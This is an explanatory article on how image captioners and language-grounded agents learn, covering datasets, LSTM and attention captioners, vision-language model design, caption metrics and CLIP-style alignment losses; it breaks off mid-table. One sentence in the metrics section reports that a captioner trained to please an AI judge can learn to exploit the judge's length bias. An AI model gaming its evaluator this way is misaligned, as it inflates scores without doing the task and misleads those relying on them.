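# Image captioning and agents that learn language by acting: how learning from a fixed dataset differs from learning through one's own actions

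## What are image captioning and language grounding, and how are they said to differ?

Image captioning is the task of writing a sentence that describes a picture, such as "a pencil lying on an open notebook". Engineers train captioning programs on large collections of photographs that people have already described. Language grounding is the broader subject of how words connect to the things, properties and actions they stand for. Captioning is one way to build that connection in a machine. Another is to place the learner in a real or simulated world where it can move about, give it instructions in words, and reward it for carrying them out.

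### Learning the word "pencil"

A captioning program might start out with no connection between the word "pencil" and anything else, and learn from the collection described in *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015). The researchers took photographs from Flickr and paid online workers to describe them, which gave 413,915 captions for 82,783 training images, or five per image. A pencil may be one of a dozen objects in a photograph, and "pencil" may be one of ten words in the caption. Nobody shows the program which object the word names, so it has to find the pattern across many pairs of photographs and captions.

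Workers had to write sentences of at least eight words that each covered the important parts of the scene and left out unimportant details, so a pencil half hidden behind a mug may never be mentioned. They also could not describe anything that might have happened before or after the photograph was taken. A worker could write that a girl is holding a pencil, but not that she is about to sharpen it. The captions and images form a fixed dataset because they were collected before training began and their content does not depend on what the model does.

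*Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (Hermann, Hill and colleagues, 2017), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, describes a program that learns language by acting in virtual rooms. The objects in these rooms come in 40 shapes, including a pencil. The program sees the room from a first-person view and receives a written instruction such as "pick the pencil". It can turn, walk and pick things up. In the simplest version, the room holds two objects, and the program earns 1 point for picking up the right one and loses 1 point for picking up the wrong one. Then a new room appears with different objects. This kind of learner is a situated agent, meaning that it receives observations and chooses actions that affect what it observes next. Its observation stream is the ordered sequence of images it receives as it moves.

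The agent never gets a label showing which pixels depict a pencil, so its evidence is ambiguous too. But the designers chose the objects in the room so that the agent could resolve the ambiguity. When the instruction is to pick a pink striped ladder, the room might also contain a plain pink ladder, a pink striped chair and a blue striped hairbrush, and an agent that ignores the word "striped" or the word "ladder" will sometimes pick the wrong object. A photograph collection contains such neat contrasts only by chance. Any comparison between the two learners should account for this difference, because part of the agent's success could come from well-chosen distractors, and a captioner could in principle be given the same distractors as still pictures.

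### The machinery underneath

Both learners are neural networks, which are large arithmetic functions built from simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a unit with three inputs computes a sum of −2.0. The sigmoid curve, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1, turns this into about 0.12, which the unit passes to the next layer. Large networks have millions or billions of weights, and everything the network learns is stored in them.

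Both systems begin with an image encoder, a network that turns pixels into a list of numbers, called features, for other parts of the model to use. Raw pixels are hard to use directly because the same pencil produces very different pixel values when the light changes or the camera tilts. Ideally, the features are similar for a pencil in sunlight and a pencil in shade, but different for a pencil and a chopstick.

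Words also need to be turned into numbers. An embedding is a vector (a list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions) that represents a word, a sentence, an image or part of an image, placed so that related things lie close together. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how a language model trained on text alone gets its embeddings. Training adjusts the vectors to improve the model's predictions of the next word, and words that appear in similar contexts, such as "pencil" and "pen", end up near each other.

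Training uses a measure of error called the loss. Suppose the human caption reads "a pencil on a desk", and after "a" the captioner gives "pencil" a probability of 0.02. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct word, which here is about 3.9. If the probability were 0.5, the loss would be about 0.7. For each weight in the network, the training procedure calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over many examples. This is called supervised learning because each example includes the correct answer.

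The agent is not given correct answers to copy. It learns through reinforcement learning, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as a class of methods for making sequences of decisions. At each step, the agent receives an observation and passes it, along with whatever it has retained from earlier steps, to its policy. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that gives the probability of each action. The environment changes in response to the action, and the agent receives a new observation and sometimes a reward, which is a number. An episode is one run from start to finish. In the two-object pencil task, an episode ends when the agent picks something up or after 300 steps.

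Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. An agent that walks straight to the pencil therefore does slightly better than one that wanders.

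A captioner gets much more feedback than the agent. It is corrected on every word of every sentence, while the agent gets one number at the end of what may be hundreds of actions, with no indication of which of them deserved the credit. The agent's actions also affect what it can learn from next. If it turns left instead of right, it sees a different part of the room, whereas a captioner's mistakes on one photograph don't change which photograph it sees next.

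### Three senses of "grounding"

The psychologist Stevan Harnad did much to popularize the word "grounding". A leading theory at the time held that thinking is the manipulation of symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked where such symbols could get their meaning. If you had to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, each string of characters you looked up would lead only to more strings, and you would never learn what any of them means. Scholars do decipher dead languages from texts alone, but they already speak a language and have experience of the world. Someone trying to learn a first language from the dictionary would have neither to start from, and Harnad thought that a purely symbolic model of the mind is in the same position.

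Harnad proposed a perceptual solution, in which some elementary symbols have to name categories that the learner can pick out with its senses, using features that reliably separate members of the category from the things most easily confused with them. He suggested neural networks as a natural mechanism for learning these features. Other symbols can then build on these elementary symbols. *Visually Grounded Language Learning* (Suglia, Konstas and Lemon, 2023), a survey of tasks and models that combine images with language, repeats his example of the zebra: someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify one at first sight.

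Harnad's proposal does not require the learner to move. He listed manipulating objects among the human abilities that a theory of the mind must explain, but in his scheme the ability to recognise members of a category connects the name to the category. A network that has learned from photographs to tell pencils from pens and chopsticks would seem to have roughly what he wanted for an elementary symbol.

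Later writers use the term much more broadly. Coelho Mollo and Millière count five notions of grounding in the literature, including the common ground that two speakers establish in conversation and a program's link to a database of facts. They also object that linking a word to a sensory representation only links one internal thing to another, and doesn't explain how either comes to be about actual pencils. They conclude that a machine needs neither images nor a body for its words to refer to things. Suglia and colleagues, however, hold that physical embodiment is essential for understanding situations and events. That dispute is partly philosophical. For comparing captioners with agents, it is more useful to distinguish three narrower senses that an experimenter can measure.

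In the weakest sense of grounding, a network links a word to whole images. It matches "pencil" more strongly with photographs that contain a pencil than with photographs that don't. This is useful, but a network can do it without recognizing pencils. Pencils tend to appear with paper, desks and hands, so a network that responds to desks will often match "pencil" with the right photographs.

A word can also be grounded in a region of an image. The network then has to show which part of the image the word refers to, for instance by drawing a box around the pencil. A network that relies on the desk to predict the word "pencil" fails this test.

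Finally, a word can be grounded in action and its results. An agent told to "pick the pencil" picks up the pencil, and it acts differently when the word is "hammer". Words like "pick" can also be grounded this way, though no single object in a photograph could illustrate them.

Success in one of these senses doesn't guarantee success in another. For example, a model that draws perfect boxes around objects may be unable to move across a room. If steering towards something thin and yellow was enough to earn the reward, an agent that always fetches the pencil may never have needed to locate its edges.

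### The 2017 contrast

Attempts to connect language to a physical scene are much older than today's neural networks. Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, presented SHRDLU, which carried out typed English commands in a simulated world of toy blocks. SHRDLU did not learn any words, because Winograd had programmed the meaning of each one by hand. Three decades later, Roy and Pentland (2002), in *Learning words from sights and sounds*, built a model that took no actions but learned names for shapes from recordings of adults talking to infants, paired with camera images of single objects.

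By the mid-2010s neural networks could write passable captions, but some researchers thought the field was training them on the wrong kind of data. In *A Paradigm for Situated and Goal-Driven Language Learning*, Gauthier and Mordatch (2016) complained that conventional language tasks train systems to maximise linguistic scores on static datasets. They proposed that an agent understands language only when it can use language to achieve goals in its environment. By that definition alone, without any experiment, a captioner that only describes pictures hardly qualifies, however good its captions are.

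Hermann and colleagues put the contrast in a form that is easier to check. In a short passage on related work they grant that captioning networks can give plausible descriptions of scenes that were not in the training data. Then they list what sets these networks apart from their own agent. Captioning models, they write, typically learn vision and language from fixed datasets "as part of two separate, independent optimisations". They add that such models do not ground words in actions, or in visual input that keeps changing with the agent's own exploration. The passage contains three claims, and the sections below test each of them:

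1. Separate training. One procedure trains the image encoder, usually to sort photographs into categories, and another trains the part that produces sentences. The DeepMind agent trains its vision, language and action parts together, as a single network.
2. Fixed data. The captioner learns from a collection that other people assembled, and nothing it does can add to that collection or change it.
3. No actions and no self-chosen views. The captioner never connects a word with something it does, and never decides what to look at next.

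Hermann and colleagues compared versions of their agent with one another, but not with a captioner. The passage therefore describes how the two kinds of system differed in 2017 and provides no evidence that the differences matter for learning words. The claims also need different kinds of test. Separate training was an engineering habit, as the word "typically" implies, so it could change. Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text, now do most captioning, and records of how they were trained can show whether the claim still holds. Ordinary captioners, however, learned from fixed data and without acting almost by definition, so tests are needed to find which words or uses of words a learner misses as a result.

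The three claimed differences between captioners and agents need not occur together. Engineers can train an image encoder and a sentence generator together using only a fixed collection of photographs. They can also let an agent explore freely with an image encoder that somebody else trained beforehand. A robot that learns from recordings of people steering it connects words with actions, but its dataset is as fixed as a captioner's. The claim about actions and views also combines two conditions, that the views change and that the learner's own actions change them. A video filmed by someone walking around a room meets only the first, because it shows a pencil from constantly changing angles but the network trained on it did not control the camera.

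## How does a network turn an image into a sentence?

The design of the neural captioners of the mid-2010s came from machine translation. A translation program of the time had an encoder, which compressed the source sentence into a vector, and a decoder, which generated the translation from that vector one word at a time. In *Show and Tell*, Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014) kept the decoder but replaced the sentence encoder with an image encoder, so the decoder generated an English caption from a vector representing the image.

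### From features to words

The image encoder was a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in the picture and combines their responses layer by layer. It had already learned to sort photographs into categories. The researchers discarded its final output, a category label such as "notebook", and kept the numbers from the layer just before it.

The decoder was a recurrent network. It has a hidden state, a vector that works as its memory, and it updates this vector with every word. Karpathy and Li (2014), in *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions*, used a very simple one alongside a separate model that matches words to image regions. Their caption generator fits in three lines:

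$$b_v = W_{hi}\,\mathrm{CNN}(I)$$

$$h_t = f\big(W_{hx}x_t + W_{hh}h_{t-1} + b_h + \mathbb{1}(t=1)\,b_v\big)$$

$$y_t = \mathrm{softmax}(W_{oh}h_t + b_o)$$

The first line converts the encoder's features for the image $I$ into a vector $b_v$ as long as the hidden state, typically 512 numbers. The second line computes the new hidden state $h_t$ from the embedding of the current word, $x_t$, and the previous hidden state, $h_{t-1}$. It adds the image vector only at the first step, because $\mathbb{1}(t=1)$ equals 1 then and 0 afterwards. The function $f$ is fixed, while training adjusts the weights (the $W$s, $b_h$ and $b_o$). The third line gives every word in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For the COCO photographs, the vocabulary had 8,791 words, all those that occurred at least five times in the training captions, plus an END marker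 that finishes the sentence.

Karpathy and Li found that showing the network the image only once worked better than supplying it at every step. Vinyals and colleagues found the same and attributed this to overfitting, because a network that receives the image at every step can exploit noise in the training images that doesn't help it describe new ones. But when the image is supplied only once, the hidden state has to retain everything the decoder needs to know about it while generating the sentence.

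*Show and Tell* dealt with this by using a decoder with a better memory, a long short-term memory network (LSTM). An LSTM has a memory cell controlled by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step. The cell's new value is its old value times a "forget" gate, plus new content times an "input" gate. If the forget gate stays near 1, information from the image can pass through many words almost unchanged. Vinyals and colleagues also fed the image in as if it were the first word of the sentence, whereas Karpathy and Li added it to the hidden state. These differences are small, and Karpathy and Li described their version as simpler and faster but slightly worse in performance.

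### One caption in numbers

Training maximises the probability that the network gives to the human caption. That probability is a product, with one factor for each word given the image and the words before it, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p(S \mid I) = \sum_{t} \log p(S_t \mid I, S_0, \dots, S_{t-1})$$

Here $S$ is the caption, $S_t$ is its $t$-th word and $S_0$ is a START marker. The loss is the negative of this sum.

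Suppose the vocabulary has only four entries, "a", "pencil", "pen" and END, and the human caption for a photograph is "a pencil". The network has to predict "a", then "pencil", then END. Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. With some invented scores, this gives:

| Input so far | "a" | "pencil" | "pen" | END | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
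| image, START | 3.0 → **0.83** | 1.0 → 0.11 | 0.0 → 0.04 | −1.0 → 0.02 | 0.19 |
| … "a" | −1.0 → 0.03 | 2.0 → **0.56** | 1.5 → 0.34 | 0.0 → 0.08 | 0.58 |
| … "pencil" | 0.0 → 0.05 | −1.0 → 0.02 | −1.0 → 0.02 | 3.0 → **0.92** | 0.08 |

The bold numbers are the probabilities of the correct words. The total loss is about 0.85, which corresponds to a probability of 0.43 for the whole caption.

Most of the loss comes from the second row, where the network also gives "pen" a substantial probability. Differentiating the loss shows that the push on each score equals the gap between the word's probability and its target, which is 1 for the correct word and 0 for the others. So training pushes the score for "pencil" up by 0.44 and the score for "pen" down by 0.34, while "a" and END barely move. If the photograph had shown a pen, the words so far would have been the same, but training would have pushed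 "pen" up and "pencil" down. Only the image vector differs between the two cases, so the network can reduce its loss on both only by using the image, and in doing so it learns to connect the word "pencil" to pictures of pencils.

During training, the next input is always the human's word, even when the network would have chosen another. When the network captions a new photograph, there is no human caption, so it has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes. In a 2016 follow-up, also called *Show and Tell*, the same four researchers gradually replaced the human's words with the network's own during training, which improved the captions somewhat.

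### Choosing the words

Different methods can turn a trained network's word probabilities into a sentence. Sampling draws each word at random according to its probability. Greedy search always takes the most probable word. Beam search extends several unfinished sentences at each step and keeps only the best few.

Suppose that after "a" the network gives "pen" a probability of 0.5 and "pencil" 0.4. After "a pen", no word has a probability above 0.3, but after "a pencil", "on" has a probability of 0.6. Greedy search picks the most probable word at each step, so it chooses "pen", and its two-word continuation has a probability of at most 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Beam search with a width of two keeps the two most probable options at each step, so it considers both "a pen" and "a pencil" and finds "a pencil on", whose last two words have a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

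Vinyals and colleagues first used a beam of 20, which beat greedy search by about 2 points on BLEU, a score out of 100 for how many words and phrases a caption shares with human ones. For the follow-up they tried more sizes and were surprised to find that 3 worked best. A wider beam finds sentences to which the network assigns higher probability, so if those probabilities matched human judgement, widening the beam should never make the captions worse. The 2016 *Show and Tell* suggests that either the network had overfitted or maximising the probability of the human caption was the wrong training objective. There is some evidence of overfitting, since 80% of the captions produced with the wide beam were word-for-word copies of training captions, compared with 60% with the narrow one.

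### Attention over image locations

In the design so far, the whole picture has to fit into one vector. Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, removed this limit. They took features from an earlier layer of the encoder, where the numbers still belong to particular places in the image. This gave them a grid of 14 × 14 locations, or 196 vectors $a_1, \dots, a_{196}$ with 512 numbers each. Before each word, a small network $f_{\text{att}}$ scores every location, softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the decoder receives the weighted sum $z_t$:

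$$e_{ti} = f_{\text{att}}(a_i, h_{t-1}), \qquad \alpha_{ti} = \frac{\exp(e_{ti})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{tk})}, \qquad z_t = \sum_i \alpha_{ti}\, a_i$$

In an image with only three locations, showing a mug, a pencil and a notebook, the scores after the word "a" might be 0, 2 and 0, which gives the pencil a weight of 0.79 and the others 0.11 each. After "a pencil on a", the scores might be 0, 0 and 2, which gives the notebook the 0.79. The three image vectors are the same both times, but the scores also depend on the hidden state, which changes with the words written so far. The model can therefore give the most weight to a different location for each word.

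Attention is only loosely a form of looking, because the encoder has already processed all 196 locations and attention only sets how much each contributes to the next word. If a mug hides the pencil in the photograph, changing these weights cannot reveal it. An agent that walks around the desk receives new pixels, which might show the pencil.

Xu and colleagues also built a "hard" version, which picks a single location at random according to the weights. Ordinary training doesn't work here because a random pick has no gradient, so they used a method equivalent to a standard reinforcement learning rule. The choice of location is treated as the action, and the reward grows with the log-probability of the human caption. By 2015, then, a captioner could already learn by trial and error where to direct its attention, though only within a photograph that somebody else had taken.

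The benefit of attention was modest by BLEU, the usual measure. On COCO, hard attention scored 25.0 and the weighted-sum version 24.3. *Show and Tell*, which had no attention, scored 24.6, but it combined several networks, while Xu and colleagues used one. Drawing the attention weights over the photograph can also suggest what led to a mistake, as when the model described a woman as holding a clock.

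### How current models do it

Vision-language models still have an image encoder and a text generator, but the generator is now a large language model trained on huge amounts of text. It processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A connector links the encoder to the language model. *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on reading illegible text in images, calls this arrangement the standard recipe.

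The encoder first cuts the image into square patches and produces a vector, called a visual token, for each one. According to *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026), a common encoder uses patches 16 pixels wide, which turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 tokens. These form a 14 × 14 grid, the same size as the one Xu and colleagues used.

Alibaba's Qwen team describes a full design in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The encoder accepts images at their original resolution, so larger pictures produce more tokens. The connector, a two-layer network, merges each 2 × 2 block of neighbouring features into one token with as many numbers as the language model uses for a word. *ReLoop-UME* (2026) lists 16-pixel patches and vectors of 2,048 numbers for the smallest model, which has 2 billion weights. A 640 × 480 pixel photograph would then give 40 × 30 = 1,200 patches, which the connector would reduce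 to 300 tokens.

The language model processes these 300 vectors as the beginning of its text. A request such as "Describe this image in detail" follows, and the model writes the caption one token at a time, using the same kinds of search or sampling as before. It still uses the weighted sum from 2015, but many more times. Xu and colleagues computed one set of attention weights per word, while the 2-billion-weight Qwen model computes 16 sets in each of its 28 layers. These sets cover the image tokens, the request and the caption so far, so the model can use the image at every step without having to store everything in a single hidden state.

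Qwen3-VL also uses DeepStack, which takes features from three intermediate levels of the image encoder, where finer visual detail may survive, and adds them to the first three layers of the language model. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that these extra features cover the same grid as the ordinary ones, so they add no resolution. It isn't clear how much they help. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) found that DeepStack sped up the training of another open model but brought no meaningful gain on benchmarks.

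The models in *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), by contrast, split a large image into as many as 12 tiles of 384 by 384 pixels and add a thumbnail of the whole. The encoder turns each tile into 729 tokens, which the model packs into 243 before a two-layer connector passes them on. A detailed picture can therefore take up more than 3,000 tokens.

The connector can be much smaller than the language model. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) joined an image encoder to a language model with 743 billion weights by training only a connector with 50 million. The language model had evidently already learned a great deal about pencils from text, so the connector mainly had to put the image into a form the model could use.

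The training captions have also changed. Paid workers wrote the COCO captions, while the Qwen team used one of its earlier models to rewrite web text into fuller descriptions. The image collection *GPIC* (2026) uses captions written by Qwen3-VL because images online often have no accompanying text, or text that has little to do with them.

### How good are the captions?

Captions are hard to score because a photograph has no single right caption. The oldest common measure, BLEU, comes from machine translation. The usual version, BLEU-4, calculates what share of a caption's words, pairs, triples and runs of four words also appear in human captions, then takes the geometric mean of these four shares. If the human caption is "a pencil on a desk", the caption "a pencil on a chair" shares 4 of 5 words, 3 of 4 pairs, 2 of 3 triples and 1 of 2 runs of four. It scores 0.67 (or 67 out of 100), even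 though it puts the pencil in the wrong place. "A yellow pencil lies across the desk" may be accurate, but it scores 0 because it shares no pair of words with the human caption. Researchers usually use several human captions per image, which reduces this problem but doesn't solve it.

Later measures were meant to fix particular faults. METEOR accepts synonyms and different forms of the same word. CIDEr compares a caption with several human ones and gives more weight to rare phrases, so "pencil" counts for more than "on a". SPICE breaks sentences into objects, attributes and relations and compares those, but it matches them separately, so it can fail to capture which attribute belongs to which object. CLIPScore needs no human captions. It uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, to measure how close the caption's embedding is to the image's. Its single score doesn't show which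 part of the caption is wrong.

Researchers had reason to distrust such scores from the start. On COCO, *Show and Tell* scored 27.7 on BLEU-4, while human captions scored 21.7 when compared with other human captions. But when people rated captions from 1 to 4 on a smaller dataset, the machine's captions averaged 2.37 and the human ones 3.89. In the 2015 COCO captioning challenge, humans ranked 13th out of 16 entrants by BLEU-4. Yet human judges considered 27% of the winning system's captions at least as good as a person's, compared with 64% of the captions written by people.

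Scores based on word overlap have become less useful as captions have grown longer. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CapArena*, collected more than 6,000 human votes between pairs of detailed captions, written by 14 vision-language models and by people. They had first asked for ratings from 1 to 5, but the annotators agreed too little. From the votes they ranked the models, then checked whether automatic scores would produce the same ranking. In the table, 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse:

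| Score | Agreement with the human ranking |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | −0.57 |
| CIDEr | −0.28 |
| SPICE | 0.28 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.42 |
| Always preferring the longer caption | 0.71 |
| METEOR | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.93 |

Choosing the longer caption is a better way to judge captions than using BLEU, CIDEr, SPICE or CLIPScore. The best judge was GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, which was given the image and both captions and chose the better one. It did less well on single pairs from closely matched models, where it agreed with people 56% of the time and people agreed with one another 62% of the time. Absolute grades seem to be harder for models too, judging by the title of *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026). Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) note in *CapRL* that a captioner trained to please a judge can learn to exploit the judge's bias toward long or short answers.

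Another approach is to test whether a caption is useful by having a language model that cannot see the image use the caption to answer questions about it. For *CapProbe*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) wrote 25,650 multiple-choice questions about 346 images with the help of AI models and had people check them. They also let the model answer that the caption doesn't contain the information. Recent work tends to combine methods. *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (2026) uses paired comparisons, blind rankings and questions of this kind, while *RubiCap* (2026) still includes BLEU-4 and METEOR for completeness, with a warning that they correlate only weakly with human judgement on open-ended captions.

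Captioning has improved a great deal by these newer measures. In the votes that Cheng and colleagues collected, GPT-4o matched or beat careful human descriptions, although models still struggled with unusual scenes and couldn't reliably read the time on a clock. Less than two years later, Huang and colleagues tested 13 models, and GPT-4o came last, answering 34% of the questions correctly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 69%, though it may have had an advantage because it helped write the questions.

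Gemini and GPT-4o differ almost entirely in how much their captions leave out. When the reader found enough in a caption to answer a question, it was right about 93% of the time or more, whichever model had written the caption. But it found enough to answer 74% of the questions from Gemini's captions, and only 36% from GPT-4o's. Gemini's captions were also more than three times as long. All the models did comparatively badly on counts, camera angles and attributes such as colour and texture. Huang and colleagues report no score for human captions, but a person describing a photograph in a few sentences would surely also leave many of the roughly 74 questions per image unanswered.

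A correct answer also doesn't show where the captioner got its information. If a caption mentions a yellow pencil and the pencil is yellow, the reader will answer correctly whether the captioner got the colour from the right pixels or wrote "yellow" because pencils in its training captions were usually yellow.

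## How does a network match words to parts of an image?

A caption generator can write "yellow pencil" without showing which pixels the words refer to. Alignment networks come closer to showing this. They take an image and a text and return a score for how well the two match, rather than a caption. Training raises the scores of matching pairs above those of mismatched pairs, which is called visual-semantic alignment. If the network computes its score from separate words and image regions, a researcher can look up which region it paired with "pencil".

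### Placing pictures among words

Frome, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *DeViSE*, wanted an image classifier that could name things absent from its training images. An ordinary classifier has one output for each category on a fixed list, so it can't name anything else. Its design also doesn't encode that a pencil is more like a pen than like a submarine. Word embeddings do encode such similarities, so the researchers trained a network to place images among the embeddings.

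They did this in three phases. First, a language model learned embeddings for about 155,000 words and phrases from 5.4 billion words of Wikipedia. Then an image encoder learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Finally, the researchers removed the encoder's category outputs and trained a matrix $M$ to convert its features $v$ into a vector as long as a word embedding. The loss for one photograph was

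$$\sum_{j \neq \text{label}} \max\big(0,\; 0.1 - t_{\text{label}} M v + t_j M v\big)$$

where $t_{\text{label}}$ is the embedding of the right label and each $t_j$ is the embedding of a wrong one. A wrong label adds nothing to the loss once the right label beats it by 0.1. The researchers also tried simply pulling each image towards its label, but this gave about half the accuracy. They think the reason is that such a loss takes no account of wrong labels that lie even closer to the image.

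On the 1,000 familiar categories, the network's top prediction was right 54.9% of the time, compared with 55.6% for an ordinary classifier. On 1,589 categories with no training pictures, the right name was its top prediction 6.0% of the time and among its top five 18.1% of the time. That is far above chance, but the network could choose only from the unfamiliar names. When it could also choose from the 1,000 familiar names, its top prediction was right only 0.8% of the time. It could place a picture of a new animal near the right words, but it usually ranked a familiar name higher.

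### From whole images to regions

A caption is harder to learn from than a label because it mentions several things and doesn't show where they are in the image. Karpathy and Li built their alignment model to infer these locations from whole images and whole sentences.

The model starts with an object detector, a network that draws boxes around likely objects. It keeps the 19 best boxes and adds the whole image, which makes 20 regions. A convolutional network turns the pixels in each region into 4,096 features, and a matrix converts these into a vector $v_i$ of 1,000 to 1,600 numbers.

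A bidirectional recurrent network gives the words vectors of the same length. One half processes the sentence from left to right and the other half from right to left. The vector $s_t$ for the word at position $t$ combines the two hidden states at that position, so it can depend on the whole sentence. Karpathy and Li found that the vector still aligned most strongly with the visual concept of the word itself.

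The score for image $k$ and sentence $l$ is

$$S_{kl} = \sum_{t \in l} \max_{i \in k} v_i^{\top} s_t$$

For each word, the model takes the dot product with every region and keeps only the largest. It then adds up these best matches. The loss compares the score of each true pair, $S_{kk}$, with the scores of mismatched pairs:

$$C = \sum_k \Big[\sum_{l \neq k} \max(0,\, S_{kl} - S_{kk} + 1) + \sum_{l \neq k} \max(0,\, S_{lk} - S_{kk} + 1)\Big]$$

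The first inner sum is over other sentences paired with the same image, and the second is over other images paired with the same sentence. A mismatched pair adds nothing if the true pair scores at least 1 higher.

Suppose a photograph has two regions, one with a pencil and one with a mug, and the caption has only the words "pencil" and "mug". With invented dot products:

| | Pencil region | Mug region | Best |
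|---|---|---|---|
| "pencil" | **2.0** | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| "mug" | 0.4 | **1.5** | 1.5 |

The matching caption scores 2.0 + 1.5 = 3.5. Two captions from other photographs score lower. "Dog, ball" fits neither region well and scores 1.7, so its loss is max(0, 1.7 − 3.5 + 1) = 0. "Pen, mug" scores 3.0, because "mug" fits its region perfectly and a pencil looks a lot like a pen, so its loss is max(0, 3.0 − 3.5 + 1) = 0.5.

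The model learns only from the wrong caption "pen, mug". If "mug" has the same vector in the correct and wrong captions, its contributions cancel, and the correction only moves the pencil region closer to "pencil" and further from "pen". So the model learns most from wrong captions that are nearly right.

Choosing the best region for each word separately can scatter a phrase across the picture. In "yellow pencil", the word "yellow" might match a lamp at 1.2 and the pencil at only 1.0. Karpathy and Li therefore added a chain model, which gives each word $j$ a region $a_j$ so as to maximise

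$$\sum_j v_{a_j}^{\top} s_j + \beta \sum_j \mathbb{1}[a_j = a_{j+1}]$$

The second term adds a bonus of β for every pair of neighbouring words that share a region. If "pencil" has a match score of 2.0 with the pencil and β is 0.5, assigning the two words to different regions gives 1.2 + 2.0 = 3.2, while assigning both to the pencil gives 1.0 + 2.0 + 0.5 = 3.5. When β is zero, each word is matched independently, and when β is very large, the whole sentence is assigned to one region.

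The researchers used three collections, Flickr8K with 8,000 images, Flickr30K with 31,000 and COCO with 123,000, each with five sentences per image. They tested the model by retrieval, which means ranking all the test captions for a given image, or all the test images for a given caption. On the two larger collections the right item came first this often:

| Test set | Finding the caption | Finding the image |
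|---|---|---|
| Flickr30K, 1,000 images | 22.2% | 15.2% |
| COCO, 1,000 images | 38.4% | 27.4% |
| COCO, 5,000 images | 16.5% | 10.7% |

Retrieval tests the region matches only indirectly, since a model can find the right caption while pairing some words with the wrong boxes. Karpathy and Li got better evidence by training a caption generator on the pairs of regions and phrases their model had found. They compared its output with 9,000 short descriptions that workers had written for boxes in 200 images, and 35% of its words matched (by BLEU-1, which counts single words). The figure was 14% for a generator trained on whole images and 62% for people compared with one another. The whole-image generator's longer sentences explain some of the gap between the two generators, but the matches clearly contained information about places in the picture.

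All these scores treat image and text symmetrically, although a caption leaves out most of what a picture shows. *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language* (Vendrov et al., 2015) builds this asymmetry into the embedding space. Its embeddings have no negative coordinates, and a caption $c$ fits an image $x$ perfectly if no coordinate of $c$ is larger than the corresponding coordinate of $x$. The penalty is $\|\max(0, c - x)\|^2$. If the photograph is at (2, 3), then "a pencil" at (1, 0) and "a pencil on a notebook" at (1, 2) both get no penalty, while a caption at (4, 0) gets a penalty of 4.

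### CLIP and the contrastive loss

OpenAI's CLIP, the best-known alignment network, compares images and texts symmetrically, without dividing the image into regions. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. One encoder turns the whole image into a single vector, and another turns the whole text into one. Both vectors have length 1, so their dot product lies between −1 and 1.

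Training takes a batch of $B$ pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every text. This gives a square table with the true pairs on the diagonal. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and text $j$. The loss, which *Clipstral* (2026), a paper from the French company Mistral, sets out in full, is the average of two parts:

$$\text{loss}_{\text{rows}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \log \frac{\exp(\gamma s_{ii})}{\sum_j \exp(\gamma s_{ij})}$$

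$$\text{loss}_{\text{columns}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \log \frac{\exp(\gamma s_{ii})}{\sum_j \exp(\gamma s_{ji})}$$

γ is a learned number that increases the differences between similarities. The fraction in the first part is a softmax along a row of the table and gives the probability of picking the right text for image $i$. The fraction in the second part is a softmax down a column and gives the probability of picking the right image for text $i$.

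Suppose γ is 10, and a photograph of a pencil has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption, 0.20 with a caption about a pen and 0.05 with one about a dog. The softmax gives probabilities of 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06, and the loss for this row is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. As with the margin loss, most of the correction comes from the pen caption.

A trained CLIP can also classify images without further training. To choose among 1,000 categories, a researcher embeds 1,000 short texts such as "a photo of a pencil" and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the image's. CLIP classified 76.2% of ImageNet images correctly this way. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, but the term is looser here than in *DeViSE*, where the network had seen no pictures of the new categories. CLIP's 400 million training pairs from the web surely included many pictures of pencils with "pencil" in the text.

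### The encoders of 2025 and 2026

Retrieval has improved greatly since 2015. The table shows how often the right item came first on Flickr30K. The figures for CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2 come from *Let ViT Speak* (2026), and those for the last two models come from *Clipstral*, which lists each model's best result across several image sizes. Karpathy and Li trained on Flickr30K, while the later tests were zero-shot.

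| Model | Finding the caption | Finding the image |
|---|---|---|
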